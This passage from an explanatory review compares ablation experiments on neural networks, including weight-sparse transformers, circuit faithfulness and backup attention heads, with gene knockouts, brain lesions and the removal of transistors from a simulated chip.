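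Equal gradients might have made the network robust in some way unrelated to the number of neurons. To test this, Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and constrained the outgoing weights directly, keeping participation at 0.99. The resulting networks tolerated random deletion just as well. In this network, then, tolerance depends on how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, regardless of the method used to spread them.

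The benefit can arise without any neuron acting as a backup. If the neurons' contributions add together and each neuron has a 50% chance of deletion, the total falls by half on average. It typically varies around that average by a fraction of 1/√(effective number of neurons), which is about 8% of the average for 154 neurons and 6% for 254. All the interaction scores in such a network are zero, but the output can easily stay correct because every contribution is small.

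The result is compatible with the explanation that Morcos and colleagues gave, in which using more units makes a network more fragile. A memorising network stores many separate answers, and different units matter for different answers. In the addition network, the neurons contribute to a shared computation, so adding neurons makes each one less important.

Spare neurons were useful when the researchers retrained the addition networks to subtract, a task that uses the same frequencies but combines them differently. The concentrated network reached 90% accuracy in 640 passes through the training data, the distributed one in 1,540 and a new network in 1,410. Removing the concentrated network's nearly unused neurons before retraining eliminated about two thirds of its advantage over the distributed one, so many of those neurons must have helped it learn. A new network learned multiplication faster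 than either of them.

These are small networks trained on arithmetic, and the deletion results come from three training runs per condition. The tendency to concentrate also depends on details of the training method. Sager and colleagues found that 24% of the MLP units in a 30-million-parameter language model were nearly unused after training with Adam and one form of weight decay. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the figure was 0.9%. Concentration in the addition networks is therefore poor evidence that language models trained with AdamW leave many neurons idle.

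### Weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to use few connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Since each neuron had few connections, the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

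The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 when they mean-ablated everything else. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that an attention head or layer reads or writes. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

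Ablating only the nodes in these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models had no complete backup for these tasks that could take over within the same forward pass. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the intact model chose the wrong closing bracket when lists became long enough.

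Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method is impractical for the largest models. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it works like the corresponding part of the intact model.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reports evidence that many such circuits are not faithful. Its author trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that they have smaller circuits. The author then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model should write "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, so it can evidently assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model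 never learned. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes.

Some circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In one case, an attention head attended back to a person's name in the intact model but attended equally to every word in the isolated circuit. The circuit still succeeded because the signals it copied were strong only at names. In other cases, a node that distinguished questions or genders in the isolated circuit did not do so in the intact model.

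In a simplified version of the indirect-object task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The circuit search used only sentences where the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits found by repeated searches followed this rule, which always fails when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences.

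Part of the problem comes from rescaling in the final normalisation step, which also repairs logits in the Pythia models. With most of the model removed, this rescaling can make a few nodes that normally contribute little to an answer appear sufficient to produce it. When the author fixed the divisors at their values in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisors made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation cannot be the only cause.

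These experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, though the author concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) instead tests whether individual weights have an understandable function across all the training text, rather than on one narrow task.

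## Gene knockouts and brain lesions compared with ablations

A gene knockout disables one gene in a living cell, and a brain lesion destroys or silences one region of a brain. Biologists use both for the same purpose as ablation and face the same difficulty, which is that organisms often function almost normally after losing a part that seemed important. Some of the reasons also apply to trained networks, but others depend on the cell or brain regulating itself after the damage, which a transformer with fixed weights cannot do.

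### Single and double knockouts in yeast

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017) report in *TheCellMap.org* that only about 20% of them are essential, meaning the cell cannot live without them under standard laboratory conditions. A gene might be dispensable because another gene compensates for its loss, or because the cell doesn't need it in a laboratory dish. Removing genes in pairs helps to distinguish these cases.

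Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built about 23 million double mutants, which are strains with two altered genes. Unlike Kendiukhov's experiments on Geneformer, which altered a model of gene activity, these altered the genes themselves. The researchers grew the strains in colonies and used colony size to estimate fitness, which is 1 for normal yeast and 0 for yeast that cannot grow. The study's supplement gives the formula for the interaction between mutations a and b, which rearranges to

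ε = f(ab) − f(a)f(b)

The product f(a)f(b) is the double mutant's fitness if the mutations act independently. If mutation a lowers fitness to 0.8 and mutation b lowers it to 0.7, the two together should lower it to 0.56. If the double mutant's fitness is only 0.20, ε is −0.36. The researchers count most pairs with ε below −0.35 as synthetic lethal, meaning that the cell survives either mutation alone but not both. If the double mutant's fitness is 0.70, ε is +0.14.

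The interaction score for attention heads compares a joint effect with a sum instead of a product. Applied to fitness, it is f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + 1, so

interaction score = ε + (1 − f(a))(1 − f(b))

For fitnesses of 0.8 and 0.7, the extra term is 0.06. Two mutations that act independently by the yeast formula would therefore get a slightly positive interaction score. The two measures agree exactly when either mutation is harmless alone, as with a perfect backup.

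The usual interpretation is that a negative ε points to parallel pathways and a positive ε to a shared one. The following numbers are illustrative:

| Arrangement | f(a) | f(b) | f(ab) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pathways, either of which suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Independent effects | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Two parts of one nonessential pathway, both deleted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
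| Two parts of one essential pathway, both weakened | 1 | 1 | 0.735 | −0.265 |

The gene *ARO1* probably belongs in the first row. It helps the cell make certain amino acids, and it has strong negative interactions with *BAP2* and *TAT1*, whose proteins import the same kind of amino acid. A cell that can neither make nor import enough of them grows badly. In the third row, deleting one part has already broken the pathway, so deleting another does no further harm. Usaj and colleagues explain the positive interactions within nonessential protein complexes this way.

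The last row is an exception to the simple rule. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so Costanzo and colleagues used mutations that only partly disabled essential genes at the test temperature. If an essential pathway supplies 1.5 times what the cell needs and each mutation removes 30% of the remaining flow, one mutation leaves 1.05 times the need, which is enough, but two leave 0.735 times, which is not. The two genes seem to back each other up, but they are steps in the same pathway and neither can replace the other.

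This was the common pattern in the data. In 35 of the 44 essential complexes, members had more negative interactions with each other than expected by chance, and no essential complex had an excess of positive ones. Of the 97 nonessential complexes, 20 had an excess of positive interactions and 5 had an excess of negative ones. A negative score is therefore good evidence of backup only when the experiment removes both parts completely. The same caution applies to mild ablations, such as rounding a head's attention weights, because two slightly damaged heads in one chain could also use up a shared margin.

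Positive interactions are even harder to interpret. About three quarters of them linked genes whose products apparently work in different compartments of the cell. A mutation that delays cell division, for example, can give the cell time to correct another defect that would otherwise slow its growth. A mutation that slows the disposal of proteins can make a weakened protein last longer. Costanzo and colleagues attribute 46% of the positive interactions between essential genes to genes involved in these two processes. The final normalisation step in a transformer can likewise offset a loss without being able to do the missing component's job.

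The researchers found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. About 1,000 genes were essential on their own, and another 3,300 became essential in at least one strain with a mutation in another gene. More than half of yeast genes are therefore dispensable only while certain other genes work.

About 1,000 of the genes had few interactions of either kind. The experiment used only one growth condition, and some of these genes may matter only under others. Duplicated genes with overlapping functions may need triple knockouts to reveal their interactions, just as pairwise ablation misses a component with two backups. Usaj and colleagues estimate that deleting a gene may also have disturbed a neighbouring one for up to 7% of the genes tested.

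### Compensation triggered by damaged RNA

A double knockout can show that one gene compensates for the loss of another, but not whether the surviving gene changes its activity. In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found surviving genes that change their activity in zebrafish and mouse cells. A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into messenger RNA and then translating that RNA. Some mutations put a stop signal too early in the RNA, and the cell usually destroys RNA with this fault. When this happened to RNA from the zebrafish gene *hbegfa*, a related gene, *hbegfb*, became more active.

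Several experiments suggested that the trigger was the destruction of the mutated gene's RNA rather than the missing protein. When researchers injected normal RNA to supply the protein in four kinds of mutant fish, the related genes stayed just as active. Disabling *upf1*, a gene cells need to destroy faulty RNA, ended the response in three kinds of mutant. Normal embryos also responded when injected with RNA that breaks down quickly, but not with versions that resist breakdown.

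Deleting a whole gene therefore also removes the trigger. El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying starts, in three cases in fish and three in mouse cells. The related gene they were tracking did not become more active in any of the six. Fish with a small mutation in the gene *egfl7* looked normal, but fish that lacked the whole gene had pronounced blood vessel defects.

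The two mutations differ in whether the cell receives a signal to compensate. The choice between zero and resample ablation can also change how important a component appears, but for a different reason.

The response favours genes whose sequences resemble that of the mutated gene. In the mouse cells, at least half of these genes became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that links the breakdown of RNA outside the nucleus to increased gene transcription inside it. Its researchers propose that leftover RNA fragments guide ILF3 to genes with a matching sequence. Compensation weakened when they mutated that sequence, according to the Whitehead Institute.

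Similar sequences often produce similar proteins, so the extra activity is often useful. But the cell matches sequences regardless of whether the lost function has returned. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element is sufficient for transcriptional adaptation* notes that the response can make an organism's condition worse, depending on which genes it affects. The response may also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports compensation in human cells at an early stage of turning into neurons, but none in more mature cells.

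Ablating a name mover head in GPT-2 Small leaves no equivalent of RNA fragments, only a different vector in the residual stream. The network's response still resembles the graded responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured in zebrafish. For three of the genes, fish with one normal and one faulty copy compensated less than fish with two faulty copies, so compensation increased with the damage and did not require the gene to fail completely.

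### Silencing one or both hemispheres in mice

Genetic compensation requires the cell to make more RNA, but a brain can recover much faster if another region already holds the missing information. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied this in mice preparing to move. Before the movement, neurons in the premotor cortex maintain a pattern of activity that depends on which movement the mouse is planning. Networks can sustain such patterns through positive feedback, in which neurons keep each other active. Feedback can also preserve or amplify an error, so one would expect the plan to be fragile.

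The researchers used light to silence genetically modified neurons, a technique called optogenetics, across a large part of the premotor cortex in one hemisphere. The activity pattern specific to the planned movement soon returned. It did not return when they silenced both hemispheres. They concluded that information from one hemisphere corrects disturbances in the other.

They also cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain preparatory activity independently. Each therefore has a circuit sufficient for holding a plan, but a hemisphere that has lost its activity pattern still needs a source for the correct one to recover the plan.

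The connection between hemispheres must also do more than average their activity. Suppose the left side has a value of 1 and the right side falls to 0. If each then moves to the average, both end at 0.5 and half the signal is lost. Li and colleagues built models from redundant modules with selective connections between them, and these were about as robust as the mice.

The effects follow the same pattern as for two components that can replace each other, but the repair happens in a different place. An ablated name mover head stays ablated and later heads change the output, whereas the silenced hemisphere in the mouse regains its own activity pattern. Causal tracing is a closer comparison because it restores a missing activation from a stored copy, although the researcher supplies that copy.

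### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Silencing a brain region can stop a skill even when the region is not necessary for it. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing a region in rats and songbirds could impair a learned skill that survived permanent damage to the same region. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* quotes Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, as saying that a sudden manipulation can also "produce effects at a distance".

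For example, suppose a neuron that helps control a movement receives 6 units of steady input from region A and an average of 4 units from region B, whose input also carries the timing of the movement. The neuron needs a total of about 8 to work. Silencing A reduces the total to 4, so the movement stops even though A contributed nothing to its timing.

Over the next few days, the neuron might become 2.5 times as sensitive. B's average input of 4 would then have the effect of 10, and the movement would return without A. This is called homeostatic plasticity: neurons change their excitability or the strength of their connections to keep their average activity near a certain level.

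However, homeostatic plasticity cannot replace lost information. If A had carried the timing and B had supplied only steady input, the neuron would recover its average activity but not the right pattern. A normal level of activity after a lesion therefore does not show that a skill has returned. If the skill does return, the rest of the brain must be able to perform it.

Zero ablation can mislead in the same way as sudden silencing. Zeroing the always-on neurons Yavuz studied in Qwen3-0.6B hurt the model's answers, while resampling their activations had little effect. A neuroscientist might prefer to replace a region's activity with a typical value, but silencing is closer to zero ablation.

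Silencing neurons also has side effects that an experimenter may not expect. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that suppressing neurons at one site produced mixed responses elsewhere in the local network, rather than just spreading suppression. Ablating an attention head also changes later components, but a researcher can record all of them or hold them at their original values. To measure a direct effect in a brain, an experimenter would have to control every neuron downstream.

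Permanent lesions have the opposite weakness, because they give other regions time to take over. *Methods matter* describes how the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements in primates. Destroying either area causes only temporary difficulty, but destroying both causes lasting difficulty. Someone who examined an animal only after it had recovered from a single lesion might conclude that the destroyed area had never contributed to these movements.

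Studies of the motor cortex disagree in similar ways. Lesions there impair movement without abolishing it, partly because the brain compensates over time. *Light Up the Brain* notes that some results from optogenetic silencing do not match those from lesions. In Reardon (2015), *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, who helped develop optogenetics, says the difference does not surprise him because the brain operates on several time scales.

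Suddenly silencing a brain region measures how much the brain depends on it at that moment, including any steady input it supplies to other regions, while a permanent lesion measures what the brain can do after it adapts. Ablating a network component resembles sudden silencing. Retraining the network while the component stays off, as Miao and Dobs did with their face units, resembles a permanent lesion.

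### One rhythm from many different circuits

Two animals can respond differently to the same lesion even if they behaved identically before it. The best-studied examples come from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and other crustaceans. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order.

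*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a typical simulation of this circuit, with three cells, seven inhibitory connections, and nine electrical currents in each cell. A conductance sets how easily a current flows. The conductances can be set in an enormous number of ways, but the rhythm is fairly simple.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in 2004 that very different settings of such a simulated circuit produced similar rhythms. More recent models show the same thing. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, simplified circuits that all produced bursts in the same order varied widely in their settings. Seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

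These simulations show what is possible but don't measure how much real crabs differ. Measurements from real animals support part of the account. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics in an Oscillatory Network* found that the rhythm's cycle length varied between animals, but the point in the cycle at which each neuron fired varied much less and did not depend on cycle length.

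Lesions can expose hidden differences between animals that behave alike. Suppose a circuit works if two connections have a combined strength of at least 0.8. One animal has strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 0.9, so both behave normally. Cutting the first connection leaves a strength of 0.1 in the first animal, whose circuit fails, and 0.9 in the second, whose circuit still works. A circuit built from the average of the two animals would have strengths of 0.5 and 0.5, and would fail if either connection were cut. It would misrepresent both animals, because each one's circuit still works after losing its weaker connection.

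*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences cryptic variability and suggests using disturbances to reveal them. In one kind of experiment, researchers inject current into a circuit of rhythmic neurons and infer from the shift in timing how strongly the neurons influence each other. Similarly, heads that had almost no effect in intact GPT-2 Small became distinguishable once Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

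Homeostatic plasticity could allow this variety, because a neuron can reach the same level of activity with many combinations of currents and connections. But each neuron regulates only its own activity, and the rhythm depends on timing between neurons, so this regulation may preserve some features of the rhythm and not others.

### Removing transistors from a known processor

Compensation and variation between animals make lesions hard to interpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system with neither problem, a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. The chip cannot learn or adjust itself, and every simulated copy behaves identically. Engineers understand it completely, down to each of its 3,510 transistors.

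In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

| Result of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

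Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. The chip's transistors form simple parts such as adders, which add two numbers, and none is specific to a game. One game may happen to need an operation that the others don't, or may need it earlier. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Each removal correctly identified a transistor that the game needed. The mistake was treating the game as the transistor's function, and compensation did not cause it. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model if they prompt it on only one task, as the early account of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small showed.

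Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one calculation. Researchers can come closer to this in a language model by using path patching or prompts that differ in one word. Jonas and Kording mostly used standard neuroscience methods, so their result is evidence against deleting single components and checking whether a game starts, but it is less relevant to these finer interventions.

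The study also did not remove transistors in pairs, so the 1,565 harmless removals could include backups as well as parts that the games never used. Its measure was coarse, since a game that started but then behaved wrongly would have counted as working. Engineers usually explain a chip through larger units, such as registers and adders, rather than one transistor at a time. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing larger pieces might roughly separate their functions, but they do not think that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

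Their simulation depended on a connectome, a complete map of which parts connect to which. The map let them test every removal, but it did not explain the chip. A connectome of a brain would be less complete, because it would not by itself show how each neuron responds to its inputs or what type of signal each connection carries. A researcher simulating the removal of neurons would have to fill in those properties, and a removal could seem harmless only because a guess was wrong. A trained transformer requires no such guesses, because its weights include both the connections and their exact strengths, and the operation each unit performs is known. The chip is evidence that even this much information is not enough to explain what the parts do.

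### Networks, cells and brains point by point

Four differences affect how far biological results apply to trained networks. The last column separates what researchers observed from what they or others inferred.

| | Trained network | Cell or brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation after damage | Weights stay fixed during an ablation | Gene activity and neurons can adjust | Genetic response measured; role of homeostasis in recovery of skills partly inferred |
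| Communication | Layers share a residual stream | Many signals need particular connections or molecules | Structure known; effect on backup inferred |
| Wear | Stored weights do not deteriorate | Cells regularly handle damaged molecules | Damage measured; evolution of backup in response inferred |
| Repetition | Researchers can test exact copies | Individuals differ | Both measured |

Regulation in cells and transformers differs in time scale as much as in mechanism. A transformer's response to an ablation ends when the ablation does, while a cell can keep a related gene more active for as long as it carries the mutation. Within a single forward pass, normalisation is the closest thing to homeostasis, because it keeps the size of the residual stream within bounds after a component is removed. But it retains nothing from earlier passes, and like homeostasis it can restore the size of a signal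 but not its content.

All layers of a transformer share one stream, so a later head can take over a job without growing a new connection, provided its weights already respond to the right signal. Neurons need an existing pathway, such as the one between the two hemispheres of the mouse brain. This suggests backup should arise more easily in transformers than in brains, but none of these experiments compares the two directly. Veit and colleagues' comparison of image networks with and without a running sum of layer outputs gives the idea some support.

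The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. Cells have shared pools of molecules, and the amino acids yeast makes can presumably feed the same pool as those it imports. This would explain why *ARO1* and the transporter genes can partly compensate for each other's loss without their proteins coming into contact. Transformers also have some very specific connections, such as S-inhibition heads changing the queries of the name mover heads.

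Cells regularly produce and destroy faulty messages, so they have to work despite constant small errors. Usaj and colleagues say that the large number of dispensable yeast genes likely reflects the evolution of protection against genetic and environmental disturbances. This inference is reasonable, but robustness alone cannot prove it, because a system can also become robust as a side effect of learning to do something else. Chinchilla 7B, for example, compensated for missing layers although nothing in its training had required it to.

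If a spare gene does nothing while the main gene works, selection does little to preserve it, and mutations should eventually disable it. Weight decay should similarly erode a fully redundant component during network training. In both systems, a spare should last longer if it also has its own function. GPT-2 Small's backup heads fit this expectation, since some of them copy names in ordinary text. So do duplicated genes whose functions overlap without being identical. The argument predicts that degeneracy is more common than exact redundancy, but neither the yeast study nor the work on attention heads measured how common each is.

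A researcher can run the intact and ablated versions of a network on the same input, so any difference beyond small numerical errors comes from the ablation. An animal cannot be lesioned and intact at the same time, so biologists compare groups or repeat measurements. Costanzo and colleagues grew four colonies of most double mutants and repeated 40 sets of crosses at least five times to check how often the same interactions appeared.

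Repeating an ablation exactly removes measurement noise, but it does not show that other networks would respond the same way. Morcos and colleagues' 200 image networks shared a design, yet some tolerated ablation better than others. Separate training runs are therefore the closer equivalent of separate animals. Testing one released language model on a million tokens describes that model precisely, but a second training run could produce the same behaviour with different attention heads, as two crabs can produce the same rhythm with different conductances.
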